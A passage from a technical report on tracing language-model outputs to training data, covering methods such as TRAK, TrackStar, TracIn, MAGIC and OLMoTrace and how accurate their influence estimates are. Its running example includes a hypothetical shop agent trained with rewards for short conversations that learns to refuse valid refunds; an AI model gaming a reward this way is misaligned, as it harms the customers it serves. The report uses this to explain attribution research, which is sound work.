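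Computing a gradient for every sequence in the training data would take about as much computation as the original training, and a simple implementation would have to repeat it for each output. One solution is to compute gradients only for the 10,000 sequences that share the most distinctive words with the output. This takes little computation, but it excludes any record that influenced the output without resembling it. The other solution is to compress the gradients of many outputs until hundreds fit in memory. The software can then use each training gradient for all of those outputs before discarding it. Grosse and colleagues used this second approach to search at least 10 million sequences in most of their experiments, which was still a small part of the training data.

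Grosse and colleagues also took many of their outputs from a conversational assistant that developers had trained further on human preferences, but they estimated influence using smaller models without that extra training. They therefore describe their results as showing how the assistant became able to give a response, rather than why it gave that response over another. In the shop example, such results could help explain how the agent is able to write a refusal, but not why it refused this customer.

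### Compressing the gradients

TRAK, from the same year, shrinks the gradients. It multiplies each one by a table of random numbers, which turns a list of millions or billions of numbers into perhaps a few thousand, each a random mixture of all the old ones. A theorem by Johnson and Lindenstrauss guarantees that such mixtures very probably preserve the dot products between gradients, which make up most of the influence formula. The curvature table also shrinks and becomes easy to invert.

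The full method has five steps:

1. Approximate the network near its final weights by a linear model whose inputs are the gradients.
2. Compress the gradients with the random table.
3. Apply a known leave-one-out formula for linear classifiers.
4. Average over several models, each trained on a different random part of the data.
5. Set the smallest scores to zero.

The leave-one-out formula in the third step includes a correction for a record's own contribution to the curvature. In the example with 2, 4 and 9, the equivalent correction is the division by 2/3 that gives the exact answer. Park and colleagues drop the correction because it made little difference in their experiments, as one would expect with thousands of records. They report that TRAK matches the accuracy of datamodels with less than a hundredth of the computation on average, mostly on image classifiers. *Understanding What TRAK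 Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) finds that if the compressed lists are too short, TRAK may fail to separate influential records from unrelated ones.

The next step was to apply compression to the full training data of a language model. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, did so for a model with 8 billion weights and 160 billion tokens of training text. Their method, TrackStar, processes the gradient of each record $z$ and each query $q$ (a prompt with its completion) in the same way and scores the pair by the angle between the results:

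$$G(z) = R^{-1/2}\, P\, \frac{\nabla L(z)}{\sqrt{V}}, \qquad \text{score}(z, q) = \frac{G(z) \cdot G(q)}{\lVert G(z)\rVert\, \lVert G(q)\rVert}$$

$V$ holds the typical squared size of each weight's gradient, which the training software has already estimated. Dividing by the square root of $V$ stops a few weights with huge gradients from dominating the score. $P$ is the random table, which reduces each gradient to 65,536 numbers. $R$ approximates the curvature. The researchers estimate it partly from the queries, so that features all the queries share, such as a sentence template, count for less.

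Dividing by the gradient lengths in the last step keeps records with unusually large gradients from appearing at the top of every list, but it also removes information about how strongly each record affects the weights. A TrackStar score can rank records, but it doesn't estimate how much the output would change without them.

TrackStar's compressed gradients don't depend on the query, so developers can compute them once and store them, which takes about 24 trillion numbers for the 365 million passages in this training set. More recent tools combine these techniques. In *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues apply K-FAC to compressed gradients and leave out EK-FAC's extra correction, because in their experience it did not clearly improve the results.

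Another way to save work is to collect the gradients during training, when the software computes them anyway and then discards them. *Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) stores compressed versions as training proceeds. This added 2.6% to the time needed to fine-tune a model with a billion weights (train it further on a smaller set of examples), compared with 10.7% for the best configuration of an existing tool. With a larger model, the figures were 11.3% and 27.0%. The fine-tuning in these tests adjusted only a small set of added weights. To collect gradients this way, a developer must install the tool before training starts.

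### Following the training run

The influence function is calculated at the final model and ignores the path training took to reach it. Suppose the one-weight model is trained one record at a time instead of being set directly to the mean. The prediction starts at 0, and each record moves it halfway towards that record's value. The order 2, 4, 9 gives predictions of 1, 2.5 and 5.75. The order 9, 4, 2 gives 4.5, 4.25 and 3.125. Skipping the 9 lowers the final prediction by 3.25 in the first run but by only 1.125 in the second, where the later records undo most of its effect. Applied to the two final models, the influence formula gives shifts of about −1.08 and −1.96, so it wrongly predicts a larger effect in the second run.

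TracIn, by Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, follows the run itself. When a training step uses record $z$, it moves the weights by $-\eta \nabla L(z, \theta)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The loss on a query $q$ then falls by roughly $\eta\, \nabla L(z, \theta) \cdot \nabla L(q, \theta)$. If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning from the record also helps with the query. TracIn adds up these amounts over copies of the model saved during training:

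$$\text{TracIn}(z, q) = \sum_{t} \eta_t\, \nabla L(z, \theta_t) \cdot \nabla L(q, \theta_t)$$

The method does not need a Hessian. Its ideal version follows every training step and assumes that each step uses one record. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls this assumption unrealistic because training that way would be far too slow. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that using only some saved copies of the model may also make the estimates less accurate.

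Even the ideal version of TracIn credits a record with the change it made at the time, whether or not the change lasted, so it does not measure what would have happened without the record. If we measure the one-weight model's prediction instead of its loss, the 9 gets a credit of 3.25 in the first run, which is correct, and 4.5 in the second, which is four times its effect on the final model.

Unrolled differentiation finds a record's lasting effect by following a small change in the record's importance through every later training step. In the one-weight model, this gives exactly 3.25 and 1.125. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) explains that the technique can account for where a record came in the training order and how the step size changed. The full calculation required a great deal of computation, so that paper's method, SOURCE, approximates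 it. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) describes how SOURCE divides the run into segments and treats the statistics of the curvature and gradients as constant within each one.

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) computed exactly how small changes in the importance of training records affect a model's output. Their software starts from a chosen output of the finished model and works backwards through the training run, calculating at each step how much the importance of each record in that step's batch affected the output. It uses an algorithm from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) that saves only some of the model's states and recomputes the others when needed.

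Two models trained on the same data can behave differently because of random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Most methods estimate a record's average effect over these choices. MAGIC, by Ilyas and Engstrom, holds them fixed and estimates how one particular model would have behaved with different training data. This is more relevant to a customer who wants to know why the shop's model refused her, but it requires a training run that someone can reproduce exactly.

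Tracing a single output with MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For one test image and a small image classifier, MAGIC took 15 minutes, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. But unlike TRAK and EK-FAC, MAGIC repeats almost all of the work for each new output. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces this repeated work by tracing weighted mixtures of outputs. Because differentiation is linear, one backward pass can give the scores for a whole mixture, and a few well-chosen mixtures are enough to estimate the scores for many separate outputs. The paper tests this method on a language model with 92 million weights.

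The calculation can also fail over a long training run. In *MathaMAGICal* (2026), the numbers grew too large for the computer to represent when MAGIC traced the full training of a language model with 86 million weights. Limiting their size let the calculation finish, but the resulting scores barely predicted the results of retraining. MAGIC worked well over stretches of 100 training steps, including on a somewhat larger model. It may therefore be better suited to a short round of fine-tuning than to the months of training that produce a large model.

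### From the output back to the records

When the influence formula measures the model's loss on the output, swapping the record and the output leaves the result unchanged. So instead of estimating how learning from a record would change the loss on the output, one can estimate how learning from the output would change the loss on the record. Ko and colleagues proposed this idea in 2024, and Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) build a method called DABGO on it in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*.

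To trace an output to training records, Berdoz and colleagues make two copies of the trained model. They train one copy for ten steps to make the output more probable, and the other for ten steps in the opposite direction to make it less probable. They then measure both copies' loss on every training record and rank the records by the size of the difference between the two losses. The method requires no gradients for the training records, but all the training data has to be run through both copies for each new output. Berdoz and colleagues tested it on small models that they had trained on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia text and 2 million tokens of literature.

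DABGO ignores the sign of the difference, so a record that made the refusal less probable can rank as high as one that made it more probable. Someone who reads the top of the list as the sources of the refusal could mistakenly include records that made it less probable.

### Matching the text

The cheapest methods ignore the model and compare the output with the training text. BM25, a standard formula in search engines, ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. Grosse and colleagues used a simple variant to select their 10,000 candidate sequences. In their version, a word that appears in $c$ out of $C$ documents has the weight

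$$\log\left(\frac{C - c + 0.5}{c + 0.5} + 1\right)$$

and a document's score is the sum of the weights of the words it shares with the query. Out of a million documents, suppose that "refund" appears in 1,000 and "the" in 990,000. Sharing the word "refund" then counts for nearly 700 times as much as sharing "the".

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built OLMoTrace for the OLMo models, whose developers publish all their training data. Given a response, the tool highlights passages that appear word for word in the training data and lists documents that contain them. For one of the models, it searches 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens.

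It can do this quickly because the developers sorted the training text in advance. Their index lists every position in the text in alphabetical order of what follows, much as a dictionary lists words. To find the longest match that starts at a given word of the response, the software looks up where the rest of the response would belong in this list. The longest match must be with one of the two neighbouring entries. The software then:

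1. finds the longest matches throughout the response, without crossing from one sentence to the next;
2. keeps the least common ones, at most one for every twenty tokens of the response or so;
3. retrieves up to ten documents for each;
4. merges passages that overlap;
5. ranks the documents with BM25.

The first three steps, which require the most computation, took 4.46 seconds on average for responses of about 458 tokens. The machine had 40 terabytes of fast storage and no graphics processors.

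In one example, a model writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and OLMoTrace finds training documents with the same words. A user can open one and check the claim in context. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the output, or even as evidence for it. Suppose the shop used an OLMo model and the agent wrote "Opened headphones are not refundable". OLMoTrace might find that sentence on another retailer's website in the training data, even though the agent had copied it from the note in its memory.

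Exact matching can also miss a source after small changes to the wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupted a match, so long matches broke into short fragments that many documents shared, and the true source no longer ranked first.

The table compares the methods by what an investigator has to provide, what comes back and where most of the cost lies.

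| Method | Input | Result | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datamodels, Data Shapley | Models trained on many subsets of the data | A share of the output for each record | Often thousands of training runs |
| Influence function with EK-FAC | Final model, output, candidate records | Estimated change in the output's log-probability | A curvature estimate for each model, then a gradient for each candidate |
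| TRAK | Several models trained on parts of the data, output | A score for each record | A few training runs and a gradient for each record and model |
| TrackStar | Final model, query, training data | A ranking of records | A gradient for each record, stored for later queries |
| TracIn | Saved copies of the model, query | Credit for changes during training | A gradient for each record and saved copy |
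| SOURCE | Saved copies from across the run, output | Estimated effect of removal | Curvature and gradient estimates for each segment |
| MAGIC | A training run that can be repeated exactly, output | Effect of small changes in importance on this model | Three to five training runs' worth of computing for each output |
| DABGO | Final model, output, training data | A ranking by size of effect, without direction | Two readings of the training data for each output |
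| BM25 | Output, training text | Documents that share rare words with the output | A word index |
| OLMoTrace | Output, complete training text | Identical passages and their documents | A very large index, then seconds for each output |

### When the records are an agent's own episodes

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives rewards, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. Its training records are often its own past episodes, or trajectories, which are sequences of situations, actions and rewards. The same episode would be a memory record if software instead put it into the agent's input during later runs.

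For agents that learn from episodes, such as games, the natural unit to trace is the whole episode, since the benefit of a move may appear only fifty moves later. In 2023, Deshmukh and colleagues proposed a method for agents trained on a fixed collection of recorded episodes. They group similar episodes, retrain the agent without each group in turn, and check which removals change its choice in a given situation. This is leave-one-out retraining with groups in place of single records, so it requires one training run per group.

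More recent work avoids the retraining. *GUILD* (2026) uses MAGIC in imitation learning, a related technique in which an agent learns to copy demonstrations. MAGIC calculates how giving each trajectory more or less weight would change the agent's performance on the target task, which helps developers decide what further data to collect. This explains overall performance, so an investigator who wanted to explain a single decision would have to measure the effect on that decision instead.

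Attribution becomes harder when the agent collects its episodes during training, because each episode affects which ones come next. Suppose developers use reinforcement learning to train the shop's agent, rewarding it whenever a conversation ends quickly. In an early episode, it refuses a valid refund, the customer gives up, and the agent receives a high reward. It then refuses more often, and thousands of later episodes contain refusals that earned similar rewards. Deleting the early episode and retraining on the rest would change almost nothing, because the later refusals would remain. To measure the episode's full effect, the developers would have to restart training from just before it, leave it out and let the agent collect new episodes. They would need to do this many times, because chance alone would soon make the new episodes differ from the old ones.

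## How accurate are estimates of training influence?

An influence score for a training record predicts how the model would behave if it had been trained without that record. To check the prediction, researchers have to retrain the model without the record. They do this with models small enough to retrain hundreds of times, and hope that a method that works on small models also works on larger ones.

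### The linear datamodeling score

Park and colleagues introduced the standard check, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), together with their attribution method TRAK. Researchers draw random subsets of the training data, each often containing half of it, then train a new model on each subset and measure its chosen output. They add up the attribution scores of the records in each subset to get the method's prediction of that output. The LDS measures how closely the ranking of subsets by prediction agrees with the ranking by measured output.

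Suppose that a model has only four training records, A to D, and that a method gives them scores of 6, 3, 2 and 0 for a refusal. There are six ways to keep half of the records. The refusal counts here are invented:

| Records kept | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Refusals in 100 runs | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 9 | 1 | 70 | 2 |
| A, C | 8 | 2 | 90 | 1 |
| A, D | 6 | 3 | 66 | 3 |
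| B, C | 5 | 4 | 40 | 5 |
| B, D | 3 | 5 | 41 | 4 |
| C, D | 2 | 6 | 12 | 6 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. With $d$ for the difference between a subset's two ranks and $m$ for the number of subsets, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{m(m^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{6 \times 35} \approx 0.89$$

Researchers average this figure over many outputs to get the LDS. One of the two mistakes in the table comes from records A and B, which seem to teach the model much the same thing, so their combined effect is smaller than their scores predict. The other mistake is based on a single refusal and could be due to chance.

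A high LDS doesn't establish that removing record A would change the refusal rate by any particular amount, because multiplying every score by ten would leave the rankings and the LDS unchanged. *FrED* (2026) therefore goes a little too far in saying that a high correlation indicates that the scores capture each record's contribution to the output.

The check takes a lot of computation. *LoRIF* (2026) trained 500 copies of a small version of GPT-2, an early language model, five on each of 100 subsets of the training data. It also used a substitute that takes less computation, the tail-patch score, which measures how much more probable an output becomes after one extra training step on the top-ranked records. The two measures rose and fell together across most methods, but the tail-patch score tests the effect of adding records to a finished model rather than leaving them out of training.

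*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) used 400 retrained models to compare four methods on a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. MAGIC had an LDS of 0.98, SOURCE 0.39, EK-FAC 0.26 and TrackStar 0.18. An LDS of 0.26 means the predicted ranks account for roughly 7% of the variation in the actual ranks. A newer method that avoids the Hessian did no better in another fine-tuning test. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports that its best LDS was 0.11 after a wide search over settings.

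### Where the derivation fails

The influence function formula is derived for a loss with a single lowest point, which neural networks generally lack. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested the formula's accuracy on such networks. They removed one record at a time, trained the finished model a little further without it, and compared the change with the formula's estimate.

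For a tiny network that classifies iris flowers, the rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that adds curvature in every direction, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. On images of handwritten digits, a network with 2,600 weights reached 0.87, while the much deeper ResNet-50 reached 0.22. The results also varied widely between test images, and in one experiment they were clearly worse for records further down the influence ranking.

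With ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, the correlations stayed below 0.15. Basu and colleagues then trained the original model for two more passes through the data without removing anything, and the loss on one test image fell by 0.68. A change that large can hide the effect of removing one photograph. They suggested testing groups of records instead.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the disagreement between the formula and leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

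- Retraining from new random weights may lead to a different valley from the one the finished model is in.
- The constant that researchers add to the curvature keeps the estimated weights close to the old ones.
- When training stopped early, training further without a record changes the model partly because it has trained for longer.
- The formula follows a straight line where the true response to removing a record is curved.
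- Software only approximates the calculation with the inverse Hessian.

In their neural networks, the first three accounted for most of the disagreement. Bae and colleagues do not regard these three as calculation errors, because they arise from comparing the formula with the wrong quantity. They defined another one, the proximal Bregman response function. If $\theta^s$ stands for the finished weights, it gives the weights that minimise

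$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i D_i(\theta, \theta^s) \;-\; \epsilon L(z, \theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta^s\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises changes to the model's predictions on its training records, the second favours a worse fit to record $z$, and the third penalises changes to the weights. Grosse and colleagues later estimated the same kind of adjustment for language models, but in their version the model fits the record better instead of partly unlearning it.

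On the digit images, across five kinds of network, the formula's estimates had a rank correlation of −0.08 to 0.12 with the results of retraining from scratch, and of 0.52 to 0.99 with the new quantity. Each comparison used only about 20 removed records, but the small sample can't explain a difference this large. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents this reformulation as a response to the original formula performing poorly in practice, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) uses it to justify replacing the Hessian.

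Estimating partial unlearning is reasonable for a developer who wants to find mislabelled records, one of the uses Bae and colleagues tested. It fits the refused customer's question less well, because if the developers had never used the record, nothing would have kept the model's other predictions from changing.

### Several stages of training

Most language models are pretrained on a large body of general text and then fine-tuned one or more times. After fine-tuning, the weights no longer minimise the loss on the pretraining data, which can give an influence estimate the wrong sign.

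When a model is fine-tuned after pretraining, the influence formula can get the direction of a pretraining record's effect wrong. In the one-weight model from the previous section, pretraining on 2, 4 and 9 gives a prediction of 5. Fine-tuning then moves the prediction halfway towards a new record, 1, which gives 3. Without the 4, pretraining would have given 5.5 and fine-tuning 3.25, so removing the 4 raises the final prediction by 0.25. But the influence formula, applied to the pretraining records at the final model, gives $(3 - 4)/3$, a fall of about 0.33.

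Influence can also reverse within a single training stage. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith et al., 2026) predicts that one record's influence on another can change sign or peak sharply as a network moves from one phase of learning to the next, and confirms this in a toy model. A score calculated from one saved copy of the network may therefore be misleading about another.

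### Removing records together

Nearly all of these methods assume that the effect of removing a group is the sum of the effects of removing each member. This assumption fails for the kettle's two documents, since either one makes the other unnecessary. Bae and colleagues found that the straight-line error rose sharply as they removed a larger share of the training data.

The LDS cannot fully expose the problem because it also adds up the scores of individual records. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that two accounts of the data can give every record the same individual score yet differ in how records act together. The LDS rates two such accounts equally. Predicting the output for each subset directly can preserve these joint effects, but it does not produce a simple list of scored records.

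### Poor results in language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested three gradient-based methods on Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b, two chat models with about 7 billion weights each, in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* In one experiment, they fine-tuned the models on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones. This made the models comply with about 90% of harmful requests. The researchers checked whether the training example with the highest score for a harmful response was harmful.

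When half the fine-tuning data was harmful, the methods succeeded in 92.5% to 95% of cases with Llama2. When about 8% was harmful, they succeeded in 0.1% to 7.3%. A much simpler method, which compares the model's internal activity on the response and on each record, succeeded in 97.7%.

Li and colleagues give three reasons why influence estimates can be inaccurate. First, the constant added to the Hessian can be so much larger than the curvature that the calculation does little more than compare gradients. Second, it is hard to tell when fine-tuning has converged. Third, a change in the weights may be a poor guide to a change in behaviour. Harmless and harmful fine-tuning moved the weights equally far, but only the harmful data made the model unsafe. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because the influence formula depends on the direction in which the weights move as well as the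 distance.

The harmful-data test measures whether a method finds the records that researchers expect to matter, but does not test the effect of removing them. Li and colleagues came closer to a causal test by fine-tuning new models only on the records each method selected. The simpler method's selections produced better models on two of three tasks. This counts against the methods they tried, but they did not test EK-FAC or a method that follows the whole training run.

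### Another random seed

A random seed determines the random choices in a training run, so retraining on the same records with another seed gives a somewhat different model. One record's effect on the model may be far smaller than the effect of changing the seed.

Suppose the log-probability of the refusal varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1, and removing one record lowers it by 0.001. A developer would need to train about 80,000 models with the record and 80,000 without it for the average difference to reach twice its standard error. If the effects of a hundred such records simply added up, the developer would need only eight models trained with all of them and eight trained with none.

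Influence estimates are hard to check by retraining, because the mathematics behind them is most accurate for tiny changes to the data, and retraining usually shows only the effects of large ones.

Seed noise also lowers the LDS. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give the size of the effect for ordinary (Pearson) correlation:

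$$\text{measured correlation} = \frac{\text{correlation without seed noise}}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}}$$

Here $R$ is the number of models per subset, and $\lambda$ is the variance due to the seed divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. In their tests, $\lambda$ was 3.43 for an image classifier and 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. Even a perfect method would therefore score only about 0.48 for the image classifier with one model per subset, or 0.77 with five. For GPT-2, it would score about 0.85 with one model and 0.96 with five.

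MAGIC's score of 0.98 is above both GPT-2 limits, most likely because the retrained models in that comparison shared the original run's random choices, which MAGIC is designed to hold fixed. If so, the score measures how well MAGIC predicts variations on one run, and may be less informative about models trained with other seeds.

Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from how much models trained on the same subset differ, then subtract it. With two models per subset, they could reproduce the score usually obtained with five, using between a fifth and a half of the retraining.

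In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) respond to earlier criticism of leave-one-out by arguing that it is "not broken, just noisy". They treat training as a random draw from the models a dataset might produce. They think a good method should predict how removing a record changes the distribution of those models, but should not be expected to predict the next model drawn.

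The distribution of predictions across retrained models can also show effects that the average misses. In a small regression task, removing one training point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing another shifted the average only modestly but made the retrained models disagree much more. Similarly, a training record could have no effect on an average refusal rate of 50% but determine whether most models refuse about half the time or some always refuse and others never do.

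Mlodozeniec and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions on the training process, following a record's effect through a long run gives nearly the same answer as the influence function. The proof doesn't require the loss to have a single lowest point. In a small regression test, the correlation between the two estimates reached about 90% late in training. This justifies the formula better than the original derivation does, although the experiments use small networks. But under this justification, the scores describe all the models that the developers might have trained, rather than the one that refused the customer.

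### Errors along the training run

Methods that follow the training run don't require the model to have reached a minimum of the training loss, but they need an accurate description of each training step. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, checked such estimates by leaving a record out of one step and repeating the rest of the run, which keeps random variation between seeds out of the comparison.

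They found that the most important mismatch lay in the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Existing methods mostly assume the plain step described at the start of this report. Developers usually train with AdamW, which averages gradients over recent steps and scales the change to each weight according to how large its gradients have been. A record therefore also affects later steps through those averages. Deng and colleagues derived a version of the calculation that includes them, and compared both versions with retraining:

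| Model | Step size | Rank correlation, plain steps | Rank correlation, AdamW steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Image classifier | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The estimates in the first row improve the most proportionally but are still close to useless. Most of the remaining error comes from assuming that each training step responds linearly to a small change. This assumption is less accurate for larger steps, and the errors accumulate over later steps, so the estimates are most accurate for records the model saw near the end of training.

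Deng and colleagues also devised a way to predict, without retraining, which records have the least reliable estimates. On two small image classifiers, the method's rankings correlated with the actual errors at 0.83 to 0.89. For choosing training data, they recommend scoring records only a few steps ahead, which in their tests did as well as or better than scoring them over the entire run.

### Removing the highest-scoring records

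Some tests remove records chosen by their attribution scores and compare the result with removing the same number at random. In one such test, Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on 130 million tokens, mostly of biosecurity material, and used MAGIC to find the 10% of tokens that contributed most to the model's performance on a biosecurity test. Retraining without those tokens raised the test loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 after random removal.

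In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) applied a similar test to pretraining. They traced attention heads, components that let a language model use earlier parts of its input. Induction heads, for example, continue repeated patterns. If "B" followed "A" earlier in the text, they make "B" more likely after the next "A". Chen and colleagues scored training samples with EK-FAC by their influence on a head's performance at its task, counting only changes to that head's own weights.

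They then repeated part of the training of four Pythia models, using the original settings, data order and seeds. These models have between 14 million and 160 million weights, and the order of their training data is public. Removing high-scoring samples, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the formation of the heads. Duplicating these samples made the heads form sooner. Removing or duplicating the same number of random samples had little effect.

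However, the heads eventually reached similar strength whichever samples the researchers removed or duplicated. Induction heads still developed when the researchers blocked learning from 95% of the samples during the period when the heads normally form. Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads arise from the training data as a whole, and that high-scoring samples mainly affect how quickly they form. If the shop agent's habit of following notes developed in the same way, the scores might correctly identify the examples that most sped up its development, but the agent would still have the habit by the end of training if all those examples were deleted.

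### Which estimates to trust

The scores are most trustworthy for groups of records in fine-tuning, because the run is short, the steps are often small, and a developer can feasibly check the scores by retraining. If the shop had fine-tuned its agent on old support conversations, a developer could remove the few hundred with the highest scores for the refusal, fine-tune again with several seeds, and compare the refusal rate with the rate after removing random conversations instead. This comparison would be useful even if the scores were only roughly right.

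The best way to estimate the influence of a single fine-tuning record is to use a method such as MAGIC on a training run that the developer can repeat exactly. MAGIC's high LDS is encouraging, but that score is based on sums over many records, so an important claim about one conversation needs to be checked by retraining without that conversation. The result may also differ with another seed.

Training influence is harder to estimate for pretraining. Quirke and colleagues advise using the method that comes closest to a full calculation through the training run, within the limits of time and computing power, but such methods need saved copies of the model from that run. The developers of Llama and Qwen release only the final weights, so outsiders can make only cruder estimates for anything learned in pretraining. The Pythia results are good evidence that influence scores can identify groups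 of samples that speed up or slow down learning in small models. For models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, Chen and colleagues examined the top-scoring samples but did not retrain the models, because of the cost.

An influence score for one pretraining record of a large model therefore gives an investigator a reason to read that record, but not enough evidence to tell the customer that she would have got her refund if the model had not been trained on it.

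## Do the most influential training records show why the model behaved as it did?

The training record with the highest influence score may have little visible connection to the model's answer. Chang and colleagues measured how often high-influence records state the fact a model is supposed to know. They used 5,415 prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country", each with its correct completion. For each prompt, they ranked every passage in the training text of their 8-billion-parameter model twice, by influence using TrackStar and by shared words using BM25.

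BM25's top ten included a passage stating the fact for 84.5% of the prompts, and TrackStar's did for 51.5%. But one extra training step on a passage from TrackStar's list raised the probability of the right answer by 2.11 percentage points on average, while a step on one from BM25's list raised it by 0.83. In a separate search through Wikipedia sentences, those known to state the fact raised the probability by 0.52 points, and TrackStar's choices raised it by 0.90. So the passages that best support an answer are often not the ones that change the model most.

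This comparison probably understates what plain statements of a fact contributed during training. Once a model has learned a fact, one more training step on a sentence that states it will change the model very little. Chang and colleagues suspect a similar effect with very common facts, for which TrackStar found fewer supporting passages.

The difference between the two kinds of search shrinks as models improve. TrackStar ranked supporting sentences higher for larger models, and for the same model later in training. Better models seem to learn facts more from text that states them, though even the largest model in the study was far from relying on such text alone.

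Some of the remaining passages are still informative. Given a sentence about where a man called Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly completed it with "Addis Ababa". The most influential passage was about a professor in California whose first name is also Alemayehu. Chang and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model may be guessing from an association between names and nationalities. If so, the passage helps an investigator see that the model may never have learned where Shumye died, even though its answer was correct. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, an influential passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, which makes "Dutch" a sensible guess. Other passages were no help, such as the announcement for a comics podcast that was the top result for "Cadillac was formed in the city of Detroit".

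When a question requires reasoning, the answer may not be written down anywhere. Ruis and colleagues (2024) found that the influential documents for such questions tended to show procedures rather than answers. If a model works out the slope of a line through two points, for example, an influential document might show how to calculate a slope using other numbers. That document shows how the model could have reached its answer, so it arguably explains the answer better than a page that happens to contain the same number. For factual questions, Sindlinger and colleagues report that the same study found a supporting document among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. The study used models with 7 billion and 35 billion weights.

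### Training with and without a property

When a high-scoring record doesn't contain the answer, either the model learned from it indirectly or the method made a mistake. Sindlinger and colleagues designed an experiment to help distinguish these possibilities. They trained small models of the GPT-2 type on up to 5.6 billion tokens, and for each property they wanted to study, they did the following:

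1. They removed the training sentences that had the property, such as those with "himself" or "herself".
2. They trained one model on the full text and another on the text that was left.
3. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong.
4. They scored training sentences for their influence on the first model's answers to these questions, and counted how many of the top ten had the property.

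Each grammar question was a pair of sentences, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", and a model got it right if it gave the correct sentence a higher probability. The researchers ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one. This applies Lipton's idea of a foil, because the difference measures how much a training sentence favoured "himself" over "herself" rather than how much it made the whole sentence more likely.

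The removal usually worked for grammar. For example, the largest model's accuracy on words like "anymore" and "ever", which normally need a negative ("I'm not playing anymore"), fell from 86% to 54%. Guessing would give 50%. The table shows how well the best influence method then recovered each property in models trained on the most text.

| Property | Highest share of the top ten with the property |
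|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there", as in "There are few cars" | 86% |
| Word order in questions, as in "Which girls ran?" | up to 51% |
| Words that need a negative, such as "anymore" | up to 51% |
| "Himself" and "herself" | 30% |
| Facts, mixed public-domain and openly licensed text | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% |

The lower figures are still far better than chance for facts, because the sentences about any one fact are a tiny fraction of the roughly five million the researchers searched. But BM25 did better on "himself" and "herself", finding a sentence with the property every time, because text search is very good at finding a word that an investigator already knows to look for.

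The researchers had to measure influence on both the correct and the incorrect sentence to find the relevant records for "himself" and "herself", and for words that need a negative. An investigator using an influence method to study the shop agent's refusal may have the same problem. Many of the records that make the refusal's text more probable will only teach polite customer-service English, so the investigator should also measure each record's influence on the refund that the agent could have offered, and subtract this from its influence on the refusal.

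The results for facts are harder to interpret. Sindlinger and colleagues looked at facts whose two entities, such as Paris and France, appeared together in at least ten training sentences. They removed those sentences, as well as sentences that named only one of the entities if that entity was fairly rare. Accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3% for the Wikipedia model and from 18.8% to 15.1% for the other. Of thousands of facts, only 261 in the Wikipedia model and 52 in the other passed the third step above.

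Even for those facts, most of the influential sentences did not name both entities. Of the Wikipedia model's top ten sentences for each fact, 66% named only one entity, such as Paris without France, and 19% named both. A few stated the right relation for the wrong entity, such as the capital of Germany.

### Failure of the method or discovery about learning?

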